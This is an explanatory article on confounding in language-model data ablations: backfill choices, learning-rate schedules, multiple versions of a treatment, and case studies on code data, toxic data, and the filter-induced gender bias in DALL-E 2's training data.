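# Confounding when a subset of training data is removed or added

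## What else changes when part of the training data is removed or added

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. It gets its abilities and habits from training, in which software runs a very large body of writing through the model and adjusts its weights, billions of internal numbers, to improve its predictions. To learn what one kind of writing contributes, researchers train one model with it and another without it, then compare how the two behave. Engineers call this a data ablation. Linguists call it "controlled rearing" or "filtered corpus training" and use it to find out what evidence a learner needs to master a rule of grammar. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) treats this method as an established paradigm.

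Researchers also apply the method to dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way across situations, such as deceiving, flattering or refusing, as distinct from abilities like long division. Suppose a model trained without stories about treacherous machines deceives its users less often than a model trained with them. This shows that the stories teach deception only if the two models differ in no other way that matters, and removing the stories always changes something else. Any other difference between the models that could produce the difference in behaviour is called a confound.

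The slice is the training data that an experiment removes or adds, and the retained data is the rest of the training set. An arm is one training run, or a group of identical runs, in a comparison.

### What happens to a document in training

Before training, software splits text into tokens. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), which describes an open three-trillion-token corpus, defines a token as a subword, meaning a short word or a fragment of a longer one. At each training step, the software takes a batch of tokens, computes the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicted each token from the ones before it) and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it.

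The Allen Institute for AI and its partners released the Olmo 3 family of models along with their data and settings, which show the scale of training. The version with 7 billion weights trains on batches of 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens a step (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). When documents are shorter than a sequence, the software joins several end to end and may cut one in two to fit.

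How far the weights move at each step depends on the learning rate, which typically climbs during a short warm-up, stays constant or falls slowly, and then decays to a low final value. A document's effect therefore depends partly on when it appears in training. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that loss falls much faster during the decay than in the rest of training, and that a developer can get more out of a dataset by using it then. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that developers commonly introduce their high-quality data during the fast part of the decay.

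Training also happens in stages, and removing the same data can have a small effect at one stage and a large effect at another. Pretraining, on a huge, varied body of text, took up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. Midtraining is a late stage of base-model training on selected data. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that the term has no standard definition, and use it for any intermediate phase that mixes more specialised data into general text. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, with a lot of mathematics, code and question answering, and was followed by a shorter stage that included many long documents. Post-training turns the resulting base model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on example responses and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Ten billion tokens would be less than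 0.2% of Olmo 3's pretraining text but a tenth of its midtraining text.

### Why retraining looks like a clean experiment

Researchers can come very close to observing how the same language model would have behaved had it been trained on different text. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that starts from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, together with the internal state of the routine that updates the weights. Training from there on the original batches, in the original order, reproduces the next checkpoint. Training on altered batches instead produces a counterfactual checkpoint, the model that would have existed had the text been different. The causal effect of a property of the data is then the measurable change in behaviour that follows a controlled modification of that property. Under this definition, the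 property need not be the only cause of the behaviour, and the behaviour need not disappear when the property is removed.

Data ablations allow much more control than experiments in most sciences. The starting weights, architecture and code can all be identical in the two arms, and there are no participants who might drop out, as there are in a clinical trial. Soldaini and colleagues write that a data ablation can isolate the impact of a curation decision when architecture and training are held fixed. This is true of the decision as a whole, but dropping certain documents changes the corpus in several ways at once, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

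### The arithmetic of shares

Suppose a corpus holds *T* tokens, *n* of them about technology, and we remove a slice of *s* tokens, *m* of them about technology. Technology's share of the corpus changes from *n*/*T* to (*n* − *m*)/(*T* − *s*). The share rises if technology is rarer in the slice than in the whole corpus (*m*/*s* < *n*/*T*), falls if it is more common, and stays the same if the proportions are equal. Because the shares of all topics sum to one, other topics together gain whatever share technology loses. The same applies to languages, styles, sources, or any other way of sorting text into categories.

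The total need not shrink. Researchers can put other text in the place of the slice, and that text is called backfill. Write *B*(*X*) for some measured behaviour of a model trained on *X*, say the percentage of test questions that it answers deceptively. Let *R* be the retained data, *S* the slice and *F* a backfill with as many tokens as the slice. In a fixed-total design the slice grows or shrinks while total tokens stay constant, so other text has to shrink or grow. The measured effect is

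*B*(*R* + *S*) − *B*(*R* + *F*).

In a fixed-remainder design the researcher adds the slice on top of an unchanged amount of other text, and total tokens grow. The measured effect is

*B*(*R* + *S*) − *B*(*R*).

Adding and subtracting *B*(*R*) turns the fixed-total effect into

[*B*(*R* + *S*) − *B*(*R*)] − [*B*(*R* + *F*) − *B*(*R*)],

which is what the slice does when added on top, minus what the backfill does when added on top. If the backfill happens to consist of scrupulous customer-service transcripts that cut deceptive answers by two percentage points, then a slice with no influence whatever will appear to raise them by two. The fixed-remainder design avoids this, but its arms differ in the sheer amount of training, so part of the measured effect may be one that any text of the same length would have had. Either way the result is the effect of the slice relative to what took its place,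 even where what took its place was nothing.

Epidemiologists know this problem from studying diets. Arnold, Berrie and colleagues (2020), in *A causal inference perspective on the analysis of compositional data*, distinguish the total effect of eating more fat, where the fat is added to everything else, from the relative effect, where fat replaces protein and carbohydrate and total calories stay the same. Both are legitimate quantities, and they can differ radically. When the total is fixed, only the relative effect exists. They give the example of a day, in which an extra hour of sitting must replace an hour of something else. Similarly, in a training run with a fixed token budget, adding tokens from one source means removing tokens from another.

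*Theory and performance of substitution models for estimating relative causal effects* (Tomova, Gilthorpe and Tennant, 2022) shows how much the replacement matters, using simulated diets with known effects on blood glucose. An extra 100 kilocalories of sugar raised blood glucose by 3.20 milligrams per decilitre when it replaced protein, but by only 1.75 when it replaced a bit of everything else. Meat raised it by 0.16 when it replaced fish and lowered it by 0.78 when it replaced the rest of the diet. These numbers come from assumptions and aren't dietary advice, but they show that "the effect of meat" can be correctly estimated as either positive or negative in the same world, depending on what the meat replaces.

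### A worked example

In an invented corpus of 100 billion tokens, the slice is 10 billion tokens of long magazine articles about machines that deceive people. These articles average 2,000 tokens, and documents elsewhere in the corpus average 800. The corpus has 15 billion tokens of technology text, 8 billion of them in the slice, and 20 billion tokens of cookery text, all outside the slice. The figures below use Olmo 3's batch size of about 4.2 million tokens.

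| | Full corpus | Slice deleted | Slice deleted, total restored by repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 100 billion | 90 billion | 100 billion |
| Technology | 15% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Cookery | 20% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| All other topics | 65% | 70% | 70% |
| Mean document length, in tokens | 851 | 800 | 800 |
| Average showings of each retained token | 1 | 1 | 1.11 |
| Training steps | 23,842 | 21,458 | 23,842 |

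Technology text falls by nearly half, to 7 billion of the remaining 90 billion tokens. The amount of cookery text stays at 20 billion tokens, but its share of the training data rises because the total is smaller.

The slice contains 5 million documents and the rest of the corpus 112.5 million, so the corpus's 100 billion tokens average 851 per document. The slice is 10% of the tokens but only 4.3% of the documents, so anyone who wants to remove "the same amount" of random text for comparison has to decide whether to match tokens or documents. Removing the slice lowers the mean document length from 851 to 800 tokens, but this small drop may be misleading. If few of the remaining documents run to 2,000 tokens, the model has lost most of its training on long passages.

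Repeating retained text restores the token count and the number of steps, but not the original mix of topics or document lengths. It also introduces a new difference, since one retained token in nine now appears a second time (if none appears more than twice). New text from outside the dataset avoids the repetition but has its own mix of topics and lengths. To restore every row of the table to its original value, the backfill would need 5 million documents averaging 2,000 tokens, with 8 billion tokens of technology writing and no cookery. Such a backfill would resemble the slice in most respects other than its message about deceptive machines, which makes it the right choice if the message is the factor under study.

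Deletion without backfill also removes 2,384 training steps, so the researcher must decide whether to adjust the learning rate schedule. Suppose the rate falls linearly to zero, as in Olmo 3's midtraining. If the schedule is left alone, the shorter run stops at a tenth of the starting rate. Retained documents also move earlier in the run, so the model trains on them at a higher rate than before. If the researcher compresses the schedule to fit 90 billion tokens, the run finishes its decay. When the deleted slice was scattered evenly through the corpus, the model then trains on each retained document at about the same rate as before, with fewer steps at every level. When the slice was concentrated at the end, the rates for retained documents drop. For a document at the 85-billion-token mark, the rate falls from 15% of the starting rate in the full run to under 6% in the short one.

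Developers routinely make such adjustments. Ettinger and colleagues stretched the second half of the schedule for their 7-billion-weight model to cover 5.93 trillion tokens instead of the planned 5 trillion. They stopped the 32-billion-weight model's run early, at a final learning rate of 6.21 × 10⁻⁵, slightly above the planned 6.0 × 10⁻⁵.

Whether any of this changes behaviour depends on how much of the schedule a run completes. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) describes a development run under two schedules, one planned for 5 trillion tokens and one for 7 trillion. Loss and test scores were near-identical, but the models trained on only 140 billion tokens, under 3% of even the shorter schedule, so the decay had hardly started. The schedule can make a large difference in runs that complete it. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, training on a set of mathematical text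 was about 28 times as data-efficient when the decay was confined to the last 10% of training as when it ran throughout.

### The filter question and the content question

Suppose the hypothetical model gives deceptive answers to 12% of test questions after training on the full corpus and to 9% after training with the slice deleted. The meaning of this three-percentage-point drop depends on what the experimenter wanted to know.

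A developer may want to know what happens if the company applies this filter. The side effects are then part of the answer. If the model deceives less because it trained on less technology text, that reduction still counts, and so does any decline in its coding ability. But the experiment has to copy the real pipeline. If the company would replace the removed text with fresh web pages, the developer learns little from a training run that doesn't replace it.

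If a researcher instead wants to know what articles about deceptive machines teach a model, every row of the table is a possible confound. A model trained on half as much text about computers may misread test scenarios set in a software company, and fail to deceive because it did not recognize the opportunity. Confounds can also hide an effect. If the articles raise deception by three points, and the technical knowledge in them lowers it by three, the two arms will match and the articles will appear to have no effect.

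Whether a result is reported as "this filter cut deception by three points" or "these articles teach deception" matters when somebody else acts on it. The first claim is true of this filter on this corpus. The second implies that the drop should also appear if one replaces each article with a technology article of the same length that contains nothing deceptive, which the deletion experiment did not test.

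### Several versions of one treatment

Statisticians would say that the deletion experiment involves several versions of one treatment. *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011) uses the example of surgery. Let *Y*(*a*, *k*) be a patient's outcome when treatment *a* (surgery) is delivered by means *k* (the surgeon). The usual methods of causal inference assume that *Y*(*a*, *k*) is the same for every *k*. If one surgeon is better than another, this assumption fails, and the effect of surgery on the patient is not a single number.

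For training data, *a* is "remove the slice" and *k* covers everything that instruction leaves open: what replaces the slice, the training schedule, and the order of the remaining data. Full control over which arm gets the slice does not remove the need for the consistency assumption, which matters in randomised trials too. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) notes that what the experimenter assigned may not be precisely the treatment.

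Sometimes an average over versions is the right quantity. VanderWeele and Hernan note that a patient who cannot choose the surgeon needs the average over surgeons, and that a health system comparing surgery with radiation cannot have its best surgeon perform every operation. A regulator considering whether all developers should drop a class of text also needs an average, since each developer will fill the gap differently. A single developer who controls the whole pipeline can ask about one version. However, *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019) points out that an average applies only where the mix of versions matches the mix in the study. It recommends handling multiple versions by stating the causal question more precisely rather than abandoning it.

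VanderWeele and Hernan add that the version of a treatment can matter for one outcome and not for another. This is a problem for studies of dispositions, because models trained with different backfills may score the same on a mathematics test but refuse requests at different rates. Equal test scores therefore don't show that the choice of backfill was harmless.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to prompts, the text that a user gives a finished model. They argue that every edit to a text is a compound treatment, because the wording changes along with the meaning. Swapping a patient's gender in medical questions changed a model's answer 14.9% of the time, but merely paraphrasing a sentence changed it 14.1% of the time, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of bias.

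Three remedies from the causal literature have counterparts for training data. Researchers can narrow the intervention until its remaining versions no longer differ in any way that matters, for instance by changing a few words in a document and leaving it where it was. They can repeat the removal with different backfills and see whether the effect persists. Or they can accept an average effect over versions and check whether it exceeds the effect of an irrelevant change of the same size, as Yang and colleagues did with their paraphrases. Testing another version of a corpus requires a training run, whereas another version of a prompt takes a few seconds of computing, so researchers have to choose which versions of a corpus to test.

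## Code and toxic text: adding data on top or swapping it in

Developers include program code in the training data even of models meant mainly for conversation, partly because they believe code teaches a model to reason. In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024) added code at different stages of training and concluded that it helps with logical, legal, analogical and scientific reasoning. But Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) point out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* that the pretraining comparison was confounded by the amount of training data. The model with code processed about 42 billion tokens, while the models without it processed about 26.5 billion.

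That is nearly 60% more training, so we cannot tell from the comparison whether the code helped or whether any other 15 billion tokens would have done the same.

### The same code, swapped in and added on top

Petty and colleagues ran both a fixed-total and a fixed-remainder experiment with the same two sources, C4 (a cleaned collection of English web pages) and code from public GitHub repositories. In their "competitive" setting, every model trained on 132 billion tokens, of which 0 to 90% were code. In their "additive" setting, every model trained on 132 billion tokens of web text plus added code, which made up as much as half the total. If *m* is the share of code, the additive total is 132/(1 − *m*) billion tokens, or 264 billion at *m* = 0.5. The models had 374 million weights, which was small even then, but Petty and colleagues trained five for each mixture with different random seeds.

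The competitive setting suits a developer who has a fixed computing budget and wants to know how much of it to use for code. But a model trained on 90% code in this setting has processed only 13 billion tokens of English, and may fail a test because it cannot follow the question. The additive setting is closer to what a developer would do to improve a model's coding, but its longest run has twice as much training as its shortest.

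Three of the tests involved fine-tuning the models on a small grammatical task. In COGS, the model turns a sentence, such as one about a hedgehog eating a cake, into a logical formula. The test sentences put familiar words in new grammatical roles or familiar structures in new positions. COGS-vf is the same task with simpler formulas. In English Passivization, the model rewrites an active sentence in the passive. Petty and colleagues also tested the models without fine-tuning on BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tasks, but left out the tasks about code.

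The effects of adding code were mostly in the same direction in both settings, but differed in size and shape. More code improved performance on COGS-vf and arithmetic, and worsened it on passivization, general knowledge and finding the shared meaning of word parts. On arithmetic with five-digit numbers, Petty and colleagues' linear fits imply that moving from no code to half code raises accuracy from 25% to 31% in the competitive setting, and from 19% to 39% in the additive one. In the competitive setting, accuracy peaked at 40 to 50% code and then tended to fall, presumably because the models were seeing too little English.

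The effect of code changed sign on one task, Implicatures, which tests whether a model can tell if an indirect answer means yes or no. The fitted change in accuracy from no code to all code was −1.3 percentage points in the competitive setting and +0.6 in the additive one. These effects are small, and the models scored only about 52% on a yes-or-no task, so the change of sign could easily be noise.

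### The third arm

The additive setting has the same problem as the comparison by Ma and colleagues, since the models with more code also trained for longer. Petty and colleagues dealt with this by training a third group of models, which got the same total number of tokens as the additive models but all of it web text. This is a token-matched control. In the earlier notation, with extra web text as *F*, it splits the fixed-remainder effect in two:

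*B*(*R* + *S*) − *B*(*R*) = [*B*(*R* + *S*) − *B*(*R* + *F*)] + [*B*(*R* + *F*) − *B*(*R*)].

The second bracket is the effect of more training on ordinary text. The first is the effect of code beyond that, and it is a fixed-total comparison with web text as the backfill.

The table gives the accuracy that the fitted lines imply at 50% code, with the token-matched control in the last column.

| Task | 66bn web text + 66bn code | 132bn web text + 132bn code | 264bn web text |
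|---|---|---|---|
| COGS, familiar words in new roles | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| COGS-vf, familiar words in new roles | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| COGS-vf, familiar structures in new positions | 26% | 24% | 15% |
| English Passivization | 69% | 64% | 82% |

On familiar words in COGS-vf, accuracy rose slightly with added code (a slope of 0.025) and almost equally with added web text (0.024). Without the web-text models, the gain would have looked like an effect of code, but it came almost entirely from longer training. On familiar structures, by contrast, extra web text did not help, and code raised accuracy by about ten points more than web text did.

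The passivization results are harder to interpret. The code models did worse than the web-text models even though they had kept all 132 billion tokens of English, so a shortage of English cannot be the whole reason that code hurts. But the web-text models also got worse with more training, and an experimenter with only the additive arms would have blamed the code for that too. The figures in this row are rough because a straight line must be a poor fit for at least one group. The three fitted lines should describe the same models when there is no code, but they start at 89%, 78% and 91%.

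Petty and colleagues report the token-matched control only for the grammatical tasks, so the large arithmetic gain in the additive setting could come partly from up to twice as much training.

### What happened to the claim about reasoning

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, tested the claim more fairly than Ma and colleagues had. They trained six models with 470 million weights on 200 billion tokens each, with between 0 and 100% code. Average performance on 11 tests of reasoning in ordinary language peaked at 25% code, where it was 3.4% higher than with no code (all changes are relative, not in percentage points). At 100% code, it was 18.3% lower than with no code. World knowledge scores fell from the start, by 3.4% at 25% code and 31% at 75%.

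The 8.2% improvement in reasoning given in the abstract, which readers are more likely to remember, comes from a different experiment. In that experiment, a model trained first on half code and half text, and then on text with 10% code. World knowledge improved by about 4%. Because the order of the data changed along with the amount of code, the 8.2% reflects the whole training recipe, and the 3.4% is the better estimate of the effect of swapping in code.

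Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) found evidence against the claim that training on code improves mathematical reasoning. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* compares a model trained on a corpus of 10 trillion tokens with one trained on the same corpus after the code was removed and everything else was scaled up to fill the gap. They defined code narrowly, as standalone programs without comments or explanations, and kept documents that mix code with prose in both corpora. The model trained with code was much better at programming but, on average, 14.38% worse at mathematics. They suggest that earlier studies found benefits because those studies counted mixed material as code. Aryabumi and colleagues, for example, had included web-page markup, which contains a lot of ordinary knowledge.

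The design cannot show that code damages mathematical ability, because when code is removed from a fixed-total corpus, mathematics text replaces part of it. If code had been 20% of the corpus, removing it would have raised the amount of mathematics by a quarter. Zhao and colleagues state that they measured substitution, and they note in an appendix that code takes its share of the corpus partly from mathematics. An arm that replaced the code with web text only, keeping the amount of mathematics fixed, would help to separate the effect of removing code from the effect of adding mathematics.

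The more dramatic figures may also be unreliable. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the main model scored 47% lower when trained with code than without it. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with four other versions of the model, and each one did better on that test when trained with code. Averaged across mathematics tests, the models trained without code still scored 1.3 to 5 points higher each time.

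Zhao and colleagues then made a narrower swap, replacing some of the mathematics text with more structured mathematics text while keeping the total amount of mathematics the same. Average mathematics performance rose by 17.56%. The amount of mathematics text can't explain this gain, but the chosen texts were about five times as long as those in the original mathematics corpus, so the gain may be partly due to length.

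Developers have meanwhile kept finding code useful. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares four midtraining mixtures of 10 billion tokens each, and only the one with added code improved on the pretrained model in every test. The mixtures also differed in their mathematics and reference text, so the result is a reason to use that mixture but only weak evidence about the effect of code.

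Other designs limit how much changes at once. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) keeps 70% of the training data constant and varies only the sources within the other 30%. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) uses parallel fine-tuning sets, one in prose and one in code, which removes the topic differences that would remain in a comparison between web pages and GitHub.

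### Adding toxic text to make a model less toxic

These experiments measured abilities. Studying dispositions is further complicated because users rarely meet a model straight out of pretraining, and later stages can reorder the results. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models on nine data mixtures and compared test accuracy before and after supervised fine-tuning. The average correlation was 0.59 for models with a billion weights and 0.49 for smaller ones. For the smaller models, the correlation was negative on two tests, so the mixtures that did better before fine-tuning tended to do worse after it.

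In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a reversal of this kind with toxicity. Developers often filter toxic text out of pretraining data, but Li and colleagues added it. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The toxic share ranged from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two random seeds for each. They kept the amount of C4 constant so that any harm from the toxic text could not be due to a loss of clean text. The total therefore grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

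To measure toxicity, they had each model continue 3,000 prompts from each of two collections, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts, and scored the results from 0 to 100 with Perspective API, an automated toxicity rater. They repeated this after several treatments: a prompt asking for respectful output; steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes; supervised fine-tuning; and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. The last column of the table below gives the loss on general web text (lower is better). Each cell lists the clean model first and the model with 10% toxic data second.

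| Treatment | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
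| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

Before treatment, the model with toxic data was more toxic than the clean model, but after every treatment it was less toxic. Li and colleagues propose that a model trained on more examples of toxicity forms a more distinct internal representation of it, which later treatments can target and suppress. As evidence, they report that simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity detected toxic text about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in the model with 25% toxic data.

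The steering results make the toxic model look slightly better than it is, because steering of the same strength damaged it more. A fairer comparison is between the clean model with strong steering (loss 2.88) and the toxic model with medium steering (2.85). The toxic model then does much better on ToxiGen and slightly worse on Real Toxicity Prompts. The DPO result is more convincing because toxicity fell much further at nearly the same loss.

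### Which arm is missing

Keeping the clean text constant served Li and colleagues' purpose, but it meant that the models again trained on unequal amounts of text. A model with 10% toxic data processed about 2.2 billion more tokens than the clean one, or 11% more. Had they swapped the toxic text in, the totals would have matched, but the toxic model would have lost 2 billion tokens of clean text. A control model trained on C4 plus another 2.2 billion tokens of C4, then put through the same treatments, would settle the matter, but Li and colleagues do not report one. They did compare models at equal token counts, but only on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, where accuracy stayed between 31.2% and 32.8%. They do not report toxicity for that comparison.

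The extra tokens probably don't explain the result. Under steering, toxicity fell as the toxic share rose to 10%, then began to rise again even though the number of tokens kept growing. The toxic model's loss on general text was also slightly worse before treatment, so there is no sign that the extra training had improved the model overall.

The kind of text is a bigger worry. Forum posts are informal and conversational, and C4 mostly isn't. Training on casual argument, abusive or not, might make a model easier to steer or to train with DPO. Testing this would take a control with 2.2 billion tokens of civil forum discussion rather than more C4.

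*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) nonetheless cites the finding among several results suggesting that exposure to toxic text makes models easier to align. But it also reports that removing individual medical tokens from pretraining made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions. The paper proposes that this is because the model only has to tell unfamiliar material from familiar, which is simpler than telling toxic text from harmless text. So even if Li and colleagues are right about toxicity, their result may not carry over to other material that developers filter out.

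Meaningless filler may not be a neutral choice for a third arm, because it could change the model in ways of its own. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, added junk to a pool of 670 million tokens of web text and trained models on the result for many passes. The junk included strings of random letters and new web pages with their words shuffled. Both hurt a model with 15 million weights. But in a model with 330 million weights, most of the pools with added shuffled pages gave a lower loss than the original pool after about 11 billion tokens of training, and a small dose of random strings also helped. Mohri and colleagues suggest that the random strings may have worked as regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its training data. That benefit may be limited to small pools that a model goes through many times. Even so, a control arm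 is easier to interpret if the added text is more of the retained data.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) uses a matched arm to study a related disposition, the refusal of harmful requests. Late in pretraining, one model got 500 million tokens of safety text and another got 500 million tokens of web text. The safety corpus held only 219 million tokens, so the first model went through it more than twice, which made repetition a possible confound. Another arm, with a single pass through the safety text, showed most of the same effect. This removed the repetition but made the amounts unequal again, since that arm had less than half as many tokens as the web-text arm. Because the effect appeared in both comparisons, neither repetition nor a surplus of tokens can account for all of it.

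## Explicit images and web text: filters that removed more than their target

Removing part of the training data shifts the mix of topics in what remains, which can change a model's behaviour. OpenAI ran into this problem while preparing DALL-E 2, a 2022 model that generates images from text.

### How a filter for explicit images removed women

DALL-E 2 trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company built classifiers to detect graphic violence and sexual content, then deleted the images they flagged. OpenAI accepted many false positives to miss as little as possible, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

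To check the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit material, as intended, but it also drew almost only men for the prompt "a ceo". The unfiltered model also drew more men than women, but by a smaller margin.

OpenAI suspected two causes. Pictures on the internet may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may have flagged women too readily. Either would make the filter remove a larger share of the images of women than of men. Word counts from the captions supported the idea that this had happened, since filtering cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%.

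These figures are smaller than the change in the pictures would suggest. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to 47.8% of their combined uses. Perhaps the filter removed images of women at a higher rate in business settings than elsewhere, or perhaps the model exaggerated an imbalance in its data. OpenAI gives no count of the CEO pictures, so we can't tell how much they changed.

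### Reweighting what is left

OpenAI kept the explicit images out but changed how much each remaining image counted in training, so that the mix of subjects again resembled the unfiltered data. It drew equal numbers of images from the filtered and unfiltered sets and trained a new classifier to guess which set each image came from. For an image *x*, the classifier gives a probability *P*(unfiltered | *x*), and the image's weight is

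*w*(*x*) = *P*(unfiltered | *x*) / *P*(filtered | *x*).

An image with a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The training software multiplies the loss on that image by 4, which has roughly the effect of showing it four times. Because the classifier trained on equal numbers of images from each set, the ratio estimates how common such images are in the unfiltered data relative to the filtered data. Multiplying by it undoes the change that filtering made to their share.

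OpenAI illustrates the idea with a dataset of equal numbers of cat and dog photos, from which a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs. The table shows the calculation for 2,000 photos, using a classifier that can only tell cats from dogs.

| | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Photos before filtering | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Photos after filtering | 500 | 250 |
| Share of unfiltered set | 1/2 | 1/2 |
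| Share of filtered set | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| *P*(unfiltered) | 3/7 | 3/5 |
| Weight | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Photos × weight | 375 | 375 |

Each dog now counts twice as much as each cat, and the two animals again have equal influence on the model.

The method fails if the classifier is too accurate. Suppose it could identify exactly which photos the filter removes. Each remaining photo makes up 1/2,000 of the unfiltered set and 1/750 of the filtered set, so its weight would be 0.375 whether it showed a cat or a dog, and reweighting would leave the balance of cats and dogs unchanged. OpenAI therefore chose a simple classifier, built on a small version of CLIP (a model that matches images with captions), that could detect only broad categories.

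After reweighting, the drop in the frequency of "woman" in captions shrank from 14% to 1%, and "man" became 1% more frequent than in the unfiltered data. OpenAI then fine-tuned the filtered model with the weights, and its pictures came much closer to the unfiltered model's on the prompts that had shown the bias. This is better evidence about the cause than the caption counts, because the bias shrank while the explicit images were still missing. Fine-tuning also gave the model extra training, and OpenAI does not report a model that got the same extra training without the weights. But more training on the same skewed data seems unlikely to have reduced the bias.

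### What reweighting cannot restore

If the filter had removed every dog, there would be no dog photos to upweight, and the model would learn nothing about dogs. Reweighting also works badly when very few examples remain. A single dog among 500 cats would get a weight of about 250, and the model might memorise that photo instead of learning what dogs look like. In the same project, OpenAI found that every training image its models reproduced verbatim had many near-copies in the data.

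Even when plenty of examples survive, they may not resemble the ones the filter removed. If a filter deletes most beach photos of women, reweighting can restore the overall share of women, but only by giving more weight to women in other settings. Reweighting is also meant only to match the unfiltered data, and a model trained on that data already generated more images of male CEOs than female ones.

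Developers of image generators also tried removing less. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) reports that the adult-content filter for version 2.0 of its image generator had drastically reduced the number of people in the training data, which made it harder for users to get good pictures of people. The company loosened the filter and trained the model further. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company loosened its broad filters and added specific ones for material such as graphic sexualisation, partly to reduce the bias against generating women. In an early trial, the people in DALL-E 3's pictures tended to be white, young and female. That result can't be attributed to the filters alone, because ChatGPT now also rewrote users' prompts.

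### Quality and toxicity filters for text

Text filters also had unexpected effects. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each on different versions of C4 and the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including books, code and medical papers. Their toxicity filter removed documents that Perspective API scored above a chosen threshold. Their quality filter, which Google had used for its own models, removed the documents least like Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. They also tried inverse filters, which removed the least toxic or the highest-quality documents.

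They measured toxic generation by how often a model continued a prompt with toxic text, and toxicity detection by how well it classified toxic text after fine-tuning on labelled examples. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on all of C4.

| What the filter removed from C4 | Data kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text, moderate threshold | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
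| Toxic text, strictest threshold | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Least toxic text | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| Low-quality text, moderate threshold | 73% | +11.1% | +1.2% |
| Low-quality text, strictest threshold | 46% | +9.6% | +1.8% |
| Highest-quality text | 73% | +9.7% | −0.9% |

Removing low-quality text made toxic output more common, although one might expect a model trained on better writing to be more polite. The amount of text removed cannot explain this, because the moderate quality and toxicity filters each kept about three quarters of the data, yet the toxicity filter made toxic output less common.

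The sources of the text may partly explain this. Books in the Pile had the most profanity and sexual content of any source, but they also scored high on quality, since a novel can be well edited and still full of swearing. Medical papers, academic papers and code scored low on quality. A filter that favours text resembling books may therefore remove a lot of sober technical writing and leave fiction as a larger share of the data.

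Longpre and colleagues also removed the Pile's sources one at a time, and the source of the missing text evidently mattered more than the amount. Removing books, about 7% of the data, cut toxic generation by 6.2% and toxicity detection by 1.3%. Removing code and mathematics, 19% of the data, raised toxic generation by only 0.6%, while removing Wikipedia, 2% of the data, raised it by 4.2%.

However, C4 consists of web pages, and Longpre and colleagues found little difference in toxicity between the documents the classifier rated high in quality and those it rated low. Removing the highest-quality text also raised toxic generation, which should not happen if bookish writing were the only cause. They conclude that a single quality score can't account for the results.

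Some of the rise may also be noise. The researchers trained one model per dataset, and they list two sets of results for unfiltered C4. On one of the three generation tests, which uses prompts about gender, race and religion, the unfiltered model scores 3.4 in one set and 3.9 in the other. The 11.1% rise in the table uses the lower figure. With the other set as the baseline, the rise would be about 6%. The reductions from the toxicity filters are much too large for the choice of baseline to matter.

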